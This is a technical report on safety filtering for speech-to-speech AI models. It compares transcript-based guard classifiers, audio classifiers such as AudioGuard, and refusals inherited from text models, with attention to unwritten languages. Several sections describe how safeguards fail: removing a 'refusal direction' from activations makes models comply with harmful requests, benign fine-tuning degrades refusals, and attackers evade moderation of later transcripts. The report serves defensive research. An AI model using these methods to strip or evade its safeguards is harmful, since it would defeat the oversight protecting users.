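# Safety filtering in speech-to-speech models with no text intermediate

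## How speech-to-speech models work and why filtering them usually depends on text

A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and produces speech. Voice assistants and spoken translators run on such models. Safety filtering means catching harmful requests before a model answers them, and harmful answers before they reach the user. Developers of text chatbots usually do this in two ways. They train the chatbot to refuse certain requests, and they add a guard classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or harmful. Both methods normally work on text. But many speech-to-speech models never transcribe the user's speech, and some produce no transcript of their own reply, so a text classifier has nothing to check.

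Developers have roughly three options. They can transcribe the speech and filter the text, rely on the refusals a model learned from text to carry over to speech, or train a classifier on the speech itself. How well each option works depends on how much text the model uses internally and on whether the speaker's language has a standard spelling.

### One spoken request in three designs

Suppose a user spends six seconds asking, in a friendly voice, how to open a neighbour's front door without leaving marks on the lock.

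A cascade answers a spoken question using three separate systems. Speech recognition converts the audio to text, a text language model writes an answer, and speech synthesis reads the answer aloud. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Model Hears You*, name Amazon Alexa, Apple Siri and ChatGPT's early voice mode as examples. Filtering a cascade is straightforward because the question and the answer both exist as text. However, the text leaves out how the words were spoken. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, give the example of sarcasm, where the tone of voice can reverse the meaning of the words. They add that errors compound from one system to the next, and that running several systems in series takes time.

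Researchers still call the cascade a strong baseline, and in some comparisons it scores far higher than end-to-end models. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) quote overall scores on VoiceBench, a benchmark of spoken English prompts, of 79 for a cascade of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 38 for LLaMA-Omni, an end-to-end counterpart. Both systems date from 2024.

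An audio language model drops the recognition step and adds a speech front end to a text language model. A speech encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and a projector (many papers say "adapter") reshapes those vectors so that the text model can accept them in place of words. In Xiang and colleagues' models, the encoder comes from Whisper and the projector is just two fully connected layers, which also shorten the sequence fivefold. The text model then computes a reply. For spoken output, developers add a speech decoder that produces the waveform. The model processes the question about the lock as vectors and never produces a transcript of it.

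Many speech-to-speech models write their reply as text slightly before speaking it, which researchers call an inner monologue. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, describe several variants. Moshi predicts each stretch of text just before the matching audio. Qwen2.5-Omni has a "Thinker" that writes the text and a separate "Talker" that voices it. Their own model takes in speech without a transcript. After a special marker, it alternates between text and sound, writing each word before speaking it.

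A text-free model has no text and no text language model anywhere. The original design is the 2021 system GSLM, which Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, trained on recordings alone. An encoder produces a vector every 10 or 20 milliseconds, so at the slower rate the six-second question becomes 300 vectors. The system replaces each vector with a code from a small fixed set and drops immediate repeats. In their worked example, 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21 shrinks to 10 11 21 32 21. A language model then predicts further codes one at a time, exactly as a text model predicts words:

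p(u₁, …, uₙ) = p(u₁) · p(u₂ | u₁) · … · p(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

where each u is one code. A synthesiser turns the predicted codes back into sound.

What comes out is a continuation of the recording, since nobody trained GSLM to answer questions. It was also weak on content. Given an English word and an invented one, such as "brick" and "blick", the best version assigned the higher probability to the wrong one in 31% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A comparison system that went through speech recognition and a text model erred in 3%. (The test words were synthetic English speech.)

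### Speech tokens

The codes in GSLM are speech tokens, discrete codes that each stand for a short stretch of audio. A waveform isn't already divided into units the way text is divided into letters and words, so a tokeniser has to learn its own inventory. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) breaks the usual tokeniser into an encoder that produces a vector for each moment, a quantiser that replaces the vector with an entry from a codebook, and a decoder that reconstructs the sound. The three common ways to learn the inventory differ in how much text they need.

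One way to turn speech into tokens without using text starts from a self-supervised encoder. The widely used encoder HuBERT learns by filling in masked stretches of unlabelled audio. Researchers run the encoder over many hours of speech and group the resulting vectors into K clusters with the k-means algorithm. Lakhotia and colleagues tried K = 50, 100 and 200. The token for a new vector z is the number k of the nearest cluster centre cₖ, which minimises ‖z − cₖ‖.

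Neural audio codecs, by contrast, are designed for compression. They are trained to reconstruct the waveform faithfully, so their tokens keep the speaker's voice and the acoustics of the room. Most use residual vector quantisation, in which one codebook approximates the vector for each moment of audio and each later codebook approximates the remaining error, producing several tokens per moment. Codec training does not need text either, though some codecs use phonetic information from a self-supervised model.

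The remaining way to get tokens is to take them from a speech recogniser. A developer trains an encoder to transcribe speech, then quantises its internal vectors. *Efficient Training for Cross-lingual Speech Language Models* (2026) cites CosyVoice, a speech synthesis system, as the example. These tokens track the words closely, but the method still depends on text because the recogniser is trained on transcripts.

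Mousavi and colleagues point out that the speech tokens often called "semantic" are closer to phonetic units and typically carry no meaning. Papers use the name for tokens from self-supervised encoders and recognisers, to distinguish them from the "acoustic" tokens of codecs. Two words that sound alike get similar tokens, even if their meanings are unrelated. A filter that takes in speech tokens is therefore in about the same position as a text filter given individual letters, and has to learn meaning from long sequences of them.

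### Two meanings of "no text intermediate"

Researchers describe different kinds of systems as working without text. Some show no transcript but contain a text language model, while others meet a stricter definition and use no text at any stage.

*MOSS-Speech* (2025), from the OpenMOSS team in Shanghai, is the clearest example of a speech-to-speech model with a text model inside it. The paper describes a "true" speech-to-speech model for English and Chinese that turns speech tokens into speech tokens with no written step. But the team built it from Qwen3-8B, a text model, to keep that model's knowledge. Speech and text share the first 32 of its 36 layers, after which the network splits into a text branch and a speech branch. The token encoder was trained only on speech recognition, and much of the pre-training audio was paired with machine transcripts.

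A model labelled "speech-only" can also be built from a text model. The speech-only model in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) takes in and produces only speech, but its weights come from a pre-trained text model. The distillation paper by the same three researchers suggests why developers keep text around. They transcribed spoken English continuations and measured how predictable the words were to a separate text model (perplexity, where lower is better). With the same model size and training data, the speech-only baseline scored 151.7 and the version with inner text scored 58.9.

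| Design | Transcript of the request | Text of the reply | Text model inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | yes | yes | yes |
| Audio language model with inner monologue (Moshi, Qwen2.5-Omni) | no | yes | yes |
| Audio language model without inner monologue (MOSS-Speech) | no | no | yes |
| Text-free model (GSLM) | no | no | no |

The last column may matter most for safety. A speech-to-speech model that contains a text model could keep refusals the text model learned from written examples, while a text-free model has no such refusals to start from.

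### Where a filter can act

The earliest place to filter is the input audio. It still contains everything the user sent, including accent, mood, background noise and any second speaker, but a text classifier can't process audio directly. A filter here has to either run its own speech recognition or classify the sound itself, for instance through a shared embedding space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together regardless of language or whether they are spoken or written. *AudioGuard* (2026) criticises existing audio guardrails for inheriting harm categories from text. Those categories miss non-speech sounds and cases where the harm lies in the combination of a voice and the words spoken.

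Internal activations are the vectors a model computes while it processes a request, and only someone who runs the model can access them. In speech models that contain a text model, the activations for spoken words partly resemble those for the same words in writing. Xiang and colleagues found that, in eight audio language models, the vectors for speech and text point in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers, while the distance between them grows. The MOSS-Speech team saw similarity rise over the first 11 layers of a 28-layer model, level off, and fall again near the output. A detector fitted on written prompts might therefore work on spoken ones if it reads activations from the right layers. However, the match is far from complete. The models Xiang and colleagues tested scored about 25% lower on spoken English prompts than their base models did on written ones, and roughly two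 thirds of that loss came from the change to speech.

A filter can also check the output tokens, which exist before any sound plays. If the model produces an inner monologue, a text classifier can check it, but the monologue is not a reliable transcript of the spoken reply. In their small English models, Chou and colleagues found that the text stream could end while the speech stream continued, and they had to adjust the decoding to make the two stop together. A filter that checked only the text would have missed the remaining speech. MOSS-Speech can also answer a spoken question in writing, but it would generate that answer separately, so it may not match the spoken one. Without inner text, the filter has only speech tokens to check. Their numbering is arbitrary, and token 32 in one tokeniser is unrelated to token 32 in another, so a classifier trained on one model's tokens won't work on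 a model with a different tokeniser.

The last place to filter is the output audio. A filter there doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it suits a company that only rents the model, and it works the same way for every design. But like a filter on the input, it has the drawback of needing a speech recogniser or a classifier that works on sound.

### Three language situations

Some languages have no written form in use, which makes ordinary speech recognition impossible because there is no spelling to transcribe into. The nearest substitute is to translate the speech into text in another language.

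Other languages are written but have no agreed spelling, such as Swiss German and dialectal Arabic, which Lakhotia and colleagues mention. A developer can pick one convention and train a recogniser to produce it, but text collected from speakers will follow several. The same word then appears in different forms, which leaves a guard classifier little consistent material to learn from. Speech researchers tend to call both kinds of language "unwritten", meaning that they have no widely used standard spelling.

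A third group of languages has a standard spelling but no speech recogniser. If someone pays for enough transcribed recordings to train one, the usual text filters become possible, although they still need to handle the language well.

The inner monologue has the same limitation. *Flow-SLM* (2025) notes that models that generate text alongside speech need transcriptions for training. If nobody transcribes a language, a developer can give a model an inner monologue for it only by using text from another language.

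### Hokkien, a language between speech and text

Meta did this in 2022 with a system that translates between spoken English and spoken Taiwanese Hokkien, a language with about 15.8 million speakers (Chen, Tran and colleagues, 2022, *Speech-to-Speech Translation For A Real-world Unwritten Language*). Despite the paper's title, people do write Hokkien, but without an agreed spelling. Some use Chinese characters, and others use one of two romanisations, Pe̍h-ōe-jī and Tâi-lô.

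The system translates speech into speech tokens, called units, and then turns the units into sound. For Hokkien, the team clustered HuBERT vectors into 2,500 units, far more than GSLM's 50 to 200. They trained the encoder on 10,000 hours of Mandarin and 2,000 hours of Hokkien because the Mandarin helped the units capture tone. They then compared a version of the translator that predicts units directly from speech with one called UnitY, which first predicts text in the target language and then the units. Since Hokkien has no standard written form, the team used written Mandarin instead.

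The training data also relied on Mandarin. Few people speak both English and Hokkien well enough to translate directly, so Mandarin speakers translated the subtitles of Hokkien television dramas into English. For the other direction, bilinguals converted Mandarin text into their own mix of characters and Tâi-lô and read it aloud, which gave more fluent recordings than translating on the spot. This yielded only 35 hours of English speech paired with Hokkien. The team added 1,500 hours by machine-translating English transcripts into Mandarin and using a second model to convert the Mandarin into Hokkien units.

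The results are scored in BLEU, which measures the overlap of short sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On recorded test sentences from English into Hokkien, the direct version trained on human data alone failed, scoring 0.1. Adding the machine-made data raised its score to 6.0, and UnitY reached 7.3 with the same data. So although the direct version has no text step in its design, nearly all of its performance came from written Mandarin. UnitY also produces readable Mandarin as an intermediate step, and a Mandarin guard classifier could check it before the Hokkien speech comes out, though the paper does not discuss this.

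To score Hokkien speech with BLEU, the team again needed text. They built a Hokkien recogniser that writes Tâi-lô and compared its output with reference transcripts syllable by syllable. They trained it on 480 hours of speech with Tâi-lô transcripts, then on transcripts it had generated itself for other Hokkien recordings. It gets 9.1% of syllables wrong on a standard test. When the team converted correct Hokkien recordings into their units and back into sound, the result scored only 53.4 BLEU, so resynthesis and recognition together introduce many errors even when the translation is perfect. A text filter that relied on this recogniser would be affected by the recogniser's share of those errors. Hokkien is also better resourced than many unwritten languages, which have no subtitled television, transcribed corpus or large related language with a writing system.

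Chen and colleagues say that more than 40% of languages have no written form, citing Ethnologue, the standard catalogue of the world's languages. Ethnologue's *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* for the 28th edition supports this. It lists 7,159 living languages, of which 4,153 have a developed writing system and 3,011, or 42%, are "likely unwritten", though the two groups add up to five more than the total. The catalogue has since grown to 7,170 languages, which is too small a change to matter here.

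The figure of 3,011 is imprecise. It is the number of languages left after counting those with a known script, and Ethnologue cautions that some of those scripts may have few users. Ethnologue generally lists a script only if someone has published works in it, and it leaves out scripts that people use mainly for texting. Hokkien probably counts as written by that rule. The figure also doesn't show how many people speak these languages, and 1,431 of the languages in the catalogue have fewer than 1,000 first-language speakers.

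### Scoring a filter, and what it is supposed to catch

Suppose 1,000 spoken requests reach a filter and 50 of them are harmful. The filter flags 60 requests, and 40 of those are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73, and it is low if either one is low.

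Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

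Precision and F1 depend heavily on what share of the test requests are harmful. If only 5 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 4 of them and still block about 21 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 67% to 16%. Test sets often contain a far larger share of harmful requests than real traffic, so a filter looks more precise in testing than it will be in use.

The numbers also depend on whether the test counts abusive speech, requests for dangerous help, or both as harmful. Abusive speech means insults, slurs and threats. The utterance itself is harmful, and particular words or an angry voice are often cues to that. A request for dangerous help may have neither cue. The question about the neighbour's lock is polite and uses only ordinary words, and the harm lies in what a good answer would let somebody do.

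Audio helps much more with abuse. He and colleagues played GPT-4o clips of actors speaking neutral English sentences in a happy or an angry voice. When the model answered, it correctly identified the emotion in 85% of the happy clips and 48% of the angry ones. A classifier trained on abusive recordings can use such vocal cues and a short list of offensive words. Neither would help with the lock example, so a high F1 on abusive speech is weak evidence that a filter can stop calm requests for dangerous help.

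## The case for turning speech into text and filtering the text

A calm request for dangerous help is harmful because of its words, and developers have far more practice classifying written words than spoken ones. *AudioGuard* lists nine well-known safety datasets, including HarmBench and ToxicChat, and nearly all of that material is text. The labels and written policies that accompany it took years to develop. A developer who wants to classify speech directly has to collect much of this data again as recordings, in every language.

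A developer can send a copy of the incoming audio to a speech recogniser and check the resulting text with a guard classifier, while the speech-to-speech model works from the original audio, including the tone of voice. The same arrangement works for the spoken reply. The transcript can be fairly inaccurate because no user reads it. For the question about opening a neighbour's front door, it only has to preserve the neighbour, the door and the wish to leave no marks. A transcript also gives human reviewers something to read when a user complains about a block.

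### How AudioGuard combines words and sound

Three researchers at the University of Illinois built AudioGuard, which runs each recording through two branches in parallel. One transcribes the speech and filters the text, while the other checks for what the transcript leaves out.

The first branch, SoundGuard, works on the waveform. A pre-trained speaker-recognition encoder turns the clip into a vector, and a small network on top gives each cue a score between 0 and 1. The cues cover more than 6,000 celebrity voices, a child's voice, and sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry.

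The second branch, ContentGuard, checks the words. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the speech. TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 3 language model, then labels the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm, including fraud, weapons and self-harm.

A final step combines the two sets of scores using rules that the operator writes. A rule r names some sound cues and some content categories, and it fires when every one of them reaches its threshold:

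sₖ ≥ τₖ for every sound cue k in r, and cₗ ≥ τₗ for every content category l in r

For example, a rule against sexual content in a child's voice applies only when both branches give a high score. Each rule leads to an action (allow, block or review), and an operator can change the rules without retraining anything. Accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. The average on the team's own three test sets was 0.866 with all thresholds at 0.5, but 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9.

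Those test sets come from AudioSafetyBench, which the same team built. It has 13,535 English clips. For the multilingual part, the team used Google Translate to translate 1,350 of the English texts into each of 16 other languages, then synthesised speech from the translations. All 17 languages have a standard spelling. The team also removed harmful clips that an ordinary transcript filter already caught. This makes the benchmark hard, but its scores are therefore little guide to how a plain text filter would do on typical requests.

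AudioGuard averaged 0.871 across these three test sets and four from other researchers. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, two large models that the team prompted to judge safety, averaged 0.740 and 0.672. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, Gemini 3 took 3.2, and GPT-Audio took 2.5, but the times aren't directly comparable because the team ran AudioGuard on a local graphics card and reached the other two over the internet.

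The accuracy gap needs some unpacking too. An answer counted as correct only if it got both the voice or sound and the content right. On the spoken clips in AudioSafetyBench, the scores look very different when only the content counts:

| Judge | Voice and content both right | Content right |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 0.832 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.357 | 0.934 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.289 | 0.846 |

Nearly all of AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 on these clips comes from recognising voices, such as a cloned celebrity's. The two tie on the words alone, which is still a respectable result for the transcript approach, since a small text model with a transcript did as well as a much larger model that took in the audio. The exact margins deserve some caution because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. On one set of red-teaming clips, the paper gives AudioGuard 0.890 for getting both the words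 and the sound right but 0.790 for the sound alone, although a system can't get both right more often than it gets the sound right.

TextGuard's training labels were all in English, but it scored a higher F1 than the untuned Gemma model in all 17 languages. F1 rose from 0.657 to 0.862 in English, from 0.547 to 0.692 in French, and from 0.415 to 0.562 in Hindi. So a developer can get some protection in Hindi without labelled Hindi data. But in 13 of the 16 non-English languages, the trained classifier scored lower than the untuned model did in English.

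The team also prepared TextGuard for recognition errors by converting training texts to synthetic speech and transcribing them again, mistakes included. This raised content accuracy on the spoken clips from 0.902 to 0.936. The method takes little effort, but it needs both a synthesiser and a recogniser for the language.

### Transcripts in deployed voice products

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first model that took in and produced speech directly. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its existing text moderation classifier over transcripts of what the user and the model said, and blocked the output for certain severe categories.

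OpenAI's current voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, listen and speak at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs throughout the conversation. When a check finds something unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or end the call. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether these live checks use transcripts, audio or both. For one set of safety tests, though, it transcribes real recordings from consenting users, generates a reply and scores the reply for safety.

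OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for outside developers, describes guardrails that check a transcript of the model's reply, by default every 100 characters and once more at the end. The text usually arrives before the matching audio plays, so a guardrail can often stop a bad sentence before the user hears it.

The user's side of the conversation is harder to check. The recogniser works separately from the voice model, and its transcript may arrive after the model has begun to answer. Developers can switch off automatic replies and check the transcript of each spoken turn before the model responds, which adds some delay. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a tool that does this. But OpenAI advises treating the input transcript as a "rough guide" to what the user said.

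A separate speech recogniser can mishear words that the voice model understands. In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a caller reports a car accident. The recogniser writes "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly replies about an auto accident. The mistake is harmless here, but in a safety filter it would mean that the classifier checks one request and the model answers another. OpenAI suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript, in a side request that stays out of the conversation. The transcript should then match what the model understood more often. In OpenAI's examples, this costs three to five times as much as a separate recogniser if the model transcribes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it also gets the whole conversation so far. It also makes the filter depend on the model it is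 supposed to check, so audio that confuses the model could spoil the transcript as well.

Filtering a model's replies works better on text that the model produces alongside its audio than on a transcript made afterwards. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that moderating text produced alongside the audio caught 57–93% of the attacks tested on commercial speech generators in two languages, while attackers could easily evade moderation of a later transcript.

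### How far speech recognition reaches

Whisper, the recogniser inside AudioGuard, supports 99 languages. Meta's newer open-source recogniser, described in *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), supports more than 1,600, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. *Omnilingual ASR* measures quality mainly by character error rate, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct a transcript, divided by the number of characters in the correct version. Across 1,570 languages the largest model averages 7.1%, and in 78% of them it makes no more than one error per ten characters. On the 81 languages of the FLEURS benchmark that Whisper also supports, it averages 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper-large-v3. AudioGuard's designers meant its parts to be replaceable, so a better recogniser would be an obvious upgrade outside the major languages.

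Average error rates are much higher for languages with little training data. For 546 languages with under ten hours of transcribed speech, the mean error rate is 18.0%, and only 195 have a rate below 10%.

The type of recording also matters. Much of the language coverage comes from MMS-lab, a corpus of mainly religious material. One version of the model got 2.9% of characters wrong on that corpus and 20.3% on the spontaneous speech that Meta commissioned for the project. The two sets cover different languages, so speaking style can't explain the whole difference. But Keren and colleagues also trained a model on MMS-lab alone and tested it on FLEURS, using only languages included in its training data. It got 35.7% of characters wrong, compared with 12.0% for a model trained on all the sources. People who talk to a voice assistant sound more like the commissioned recordings than like someone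 reading scripture, so the 78% figure probably overstates how well the recogniser would work as part of a safety filter.

The team also tested the recogniser on 32 languages held out of training, giving it ten recordings with transcripts at the time of use. Its error rate was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% and 31.0% for two ordinary versions without examples. A small community could supply ten such recordings.

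The guard classifier then covers fewer languages than the speech recogniser. TextGuard has results in 17 languages, and it may fail to classify a correct transcript in one of the other 1,500 or so. A developer could add a translation step before the classifier. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the text counterpart to *Omnilingual ASR*, extends machine translation to 1,600 languages, though its errors would add to the recogniser's.

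### Which errors let harmful speech through

A transcript's error rate doesn't show whether a filter will still work on it. Keren and colleagues give a German example from models that had never trained on German. The speaker says "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") and one model writes "vas komt als nekstes". Fixing this takes five corrections in 22 characters, an error rate of 23%, and three of the four words are misspelt. A German reader would understand it at once. A list of banned words would fail on spelling like this, but a classifier trained on noisy transcripts might work.

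A much smaller error can do more damage. If the recogniser drops the word "neighbour's" from the question about the door, the transcript reads like one from someone locked out of their own house. The filter lets the request through, even though the error rate stays low.

Insults and slang are a likely weak spot because religious recordings contain little of either. The commissioned recordings probably contain few slurs too, since Meta prompted speakers with questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many casual acquaintances. A recogniser that has rarely encountered a word in training tends to write a more common one that sounds similar, so the offensive word never reaches the classifier. *AudioGuard* acknowledges that recognition errors can remove the words that would have revealed unsafe content. Training on noisy transcripts helps a classifier with damaged words, but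 it can't restore words missing from the transcript. Preventing that loss requires training the recogniser on transcribed abusive and informal speech in the language concerned.

Recognisers can also write sentences that nobody said. Whisper's decoder works partly like a language model, so it relies on what text usually comes next as well as on the sound. When the audio is unclear, it can output likely words that were never spoken. Newer systems still have this problem. Google DeepMind (2026) warns in an August model card that its Gemini 3.5 Transcribe models may hallucinate. A fluent invented sentence is worse for a filter than bad spelling because nothing in the text signals an error to the classifier.

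An operator could run a second recogniser of a different kind and send the request for review when the two disagree. Meta's release includes simpler models that predict characters from the audio with a single added layer and no text decoder. Their average error rate is 7.3% on the same 81 FLEURS languages where the best model's is 5.6%, but they have less scope to produce a plausible sentence that was never spoken.

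Transcripts also lose tone. AudioGuard's sound branch recovers some of the information missing from the transcript, but its labels cover speakers and sound events, not anger or sarcasm. A threat made in a cold voice and a joke among friends can therefore produce the same transcript and the same sound scores. Losing tone matters mainly for abusive speech.

### Text for a language with no standard spelling

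*Omnilingual ASR* covers only languages with at least one established writing system, meaning one that speakers often use and can understand, not a phonetic transcription or a private note-taking system. Keren and colleagues cite a catalogue that lacks enough information about the scripts of 2,586 languages, but they note that some of these may well be written. For a language with no agreed spelling, a developer who wants text has to choose what kind of text to produce.

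Phonetic symbols are the most direct choice. A recogniser trained on many languages can write down roughly what it hears, producing something like "vas komt als nekstes". A text classifier might recover the German sentence from this because it was trained on a lot of German text. An unwritten language has no such text to connect strings of sounds with meanings, so unless it closely resembles a written language, the classifier would need labelled phonetic transcripts. A developer who has those also has labelled recordings, and could train a classifier directly on the speech, which would preserve the tone.

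Another possibility is to improvise a spelling. Contributors to *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), a collection of African languages, partly work this way. Recording people speaking first and having other contributors transcribe them afterwards is especially useful for languages with less settled written norms, such as Maasai, Kipsigis and Fulani. A recogniser could then learn the spelling from those transcripts. However, *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025) reports that one hour of audio in a newly documented language can take up to 50 hours to transcribe, and that linguists often have to settle questions of spelling as they go. Meta aimed for ten hours of speech per language in its commissioned corpus, which at that rate would take up to 500 hours to transcribe. Its quality checkers found that spelling inconsistencies were among the most frequent problems in the transcripts. Even with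 a finished transcript, no existing guard classifier has been trained on text in that language.

Translation looks more promising for a developer starting from nothing, because it skips transcription and produces English or Mandarin text, for which good classifiers already exist. A translation system can train on recordings paired with written translations, like those Meta's Hokkien team made from television dramas, so nobody has to write down the spoken language.

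Keren and colleagues adapted their recogniser to translate speech into English. It averaged 20.8 BLEU over 101 languages in FLEURS, just behind the 21.4 of SeamlessM4T, which Meta designed for translation. On CoVoST2, a benchmark with 21 mostly better-resourced languages, the adapted recogniser scored 37.1. The languages in both benchmarks are all written, so the scores are probably optimistic for an unwritten one.

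Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, translate speech through a shared embedding space. They train a speech encoder to minimise the squared distance between its vector for a spoken sentence and the vector for the written transcript. A decoder can then turn the speech vector into a sentence in another language. The encoder covers 177 spoken languages and achieves 97% of SeamlessM4T's translation performance without training on speech paired with translations.

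It did train on transcripts, which an unwritten language doesn't have. A written translation could perhaps replace the transcript, since a sentence and its translation should have nearly the same vector in such a space. The developer would then need the same kind of data as the Hokkien team.

BLEU doesn't reliably measure whether any of these translations would be good enough for a filter. A clumsy paraphrase can make the harm obvious despite a low score, while a fluent, high-scoring translation can hide it from the filter by changing "my neighbour's door" to "my door".

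Without a standard spelling, there is also no correct transcript to compare against, so a developer can't calculate a character error rate. Speakers can still agree on whether a request is harmful, however they would spell it. Bilingual speakers could label recordings as harmful or harmless, and the developer could run the whole filter on them and count the harmful recordings it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly blocks. With about 125 harmful recordings, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. If recall were low, the same speakers could translate the missed requests by hand. Requests that the classifier catches in the hand translation point to a translation error, and those it still misses point to a problem with the classifier.

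## The case for relying on refusals learned from text

A developer can also rely on the speech-to-speech model itself to refuse harmful requests. Most audio language models contain a text model that already refuses harmful written requests. If the front end turns a spoken request into vectors close to those for the same written words, the text model should refuse it too. This option needs no transcript or labelled recordings, and it adds no delay. It also rules out a mismatch between the request a recogniser transcribes and the one the voice model answers.

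Three audio language models already rely on refusals learned from text, without further safety training on audio, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026). These refusals work fairly well on blunt English requests. When a synthetic voice read AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 0.2% of them, Kimi-Audio to 4.6% and Audio Flamingo 3 to 7.7%.

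### Refusal directions

Low rates like these don't show where the refusals come from. To find out, researchers look for a refusal direction in the model's activations. At each layer, a text model represents a prompt as a vector of thousands of numbers. Researchers average the vectors for many harmful prompts, subtract the average for many harmless ones, and scale the difference to length 1:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

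They can then remove the part of any vector x that points along r:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

With two dimensions instead of thousands, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then x′ = (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing the component along r makes text models answer English requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding r makes refusals more likely.

If speech triggers the same refusals as text, a refusal direction fitted on written prompts should also affect refusals of spoken ones. Foo and Lee (2026) tested this on five models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They took 588 harmful requests from three English benchmarks, covering 14 kinds of harm, and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a prompt about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read all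 1,176 prompts aloud. For the main test, they fitted directions on ten kinds of harm and measured the effect on the 238 pairs from the other four (drugs, hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and fraud).

They also needed a number for how strongly a model leans towards refusing. A refusal usually begins with a word such as "I'm", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and a compliant answer with "Sure", "Here" or "Certainly". The model gives every possible first word a score, and the refusal margin G compares the two groups:

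G = log Σ e^(score of each refusal opener) − log Σ e^(score of each compliance opener)

Suppose two refusal openers score 5 and 4, and two compliance openers score 2 and 1. Then G = log(e⁵ + e⁴) − log(e² + e¹) = 5.31 − 2.31 = 3.0. The model is e³, or about 20, times as likely to start with a refusal opener as with a compliance opener.

### Where spoken requests trigger a refusal

For harmful speech, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85, which makes a refusal opener more than 900 times as likely. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the text model's 28 layers lowered the margin by 7.10, to just below zero. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector, where speech enters the text model, changed it by only −0.013, about as much as removing a random direction did. The effect was small at layer 8 (−0.10) and largest at layer 17 (−9.19).

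The front end still matters despite the projector result. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's output to zero, the margin changed by −4.7, so the model uses the audio. Removing 16 directions at once at the projector changed the margin by only −0.14, but refusals may depend on the projector's output in a more complicated way that this kind of removal can't detect.

The most direct evidence for inheritance comes from swapping text and speech. Foo and Lee gave the text model written versions of the spoken prompts, fitted a direction on them, and removed that direction while the full model processed speech. Removing it had 99% of the effect of removing a direction fitted on speech. In the reverse test, on written prompts, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. So at layer 16, refusals of speech depend on much the same thing as refusals of text.

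All the speech was synthetic, however, and read out a written prompt word for word. The model may internally reconstruct something like a transcript and base its refusal on that. This hardly matters to a developer working in English, but an unwritten language has no transcript to reconstruct. In a small test with 47 paraphrased prompts, 75% of the effect remained, so the exact wording doesn't fully explain it.

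The headline figure also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones read like ordinary requests, so the fitted direction may partly capture phrasing. With naturally written harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 fell to −1.79. As a control, Foo and Lee fitted eight directions that separated one set of harmless prompts from another. These moved the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The effect with natural prompts is much larger than the average control effect but slightly smaller than the largest, so harmful content could account for only a modest share of it.

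A change in the first word doesn't always change the answer either:

| Model | Harmful spoken requests refused | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | −7.10 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral | 0.60 | −5.56 | 0.49 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.68 | −4.22 | 0.24 |
| Ultravox | 0.83 | −7.69 | 0.10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0.87 | −6.03 | 0.00 |

The change in G for Audio Flamingo 3 isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers fitted and tested its direction on the same prompts. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins (13.12 and 8.18), so their margins probably stayed positive after the removal. That would explain why they mostly kept refusing, though the starting margins come from a separate run.

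The researchers had to leave out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing to begin with. The text model it is built on, Llama 3.1 8B, refuses nearly all harmful requests in written English. A speech model built on a text model that refuses harmful requests therefore does not necessarily refuse them itself.

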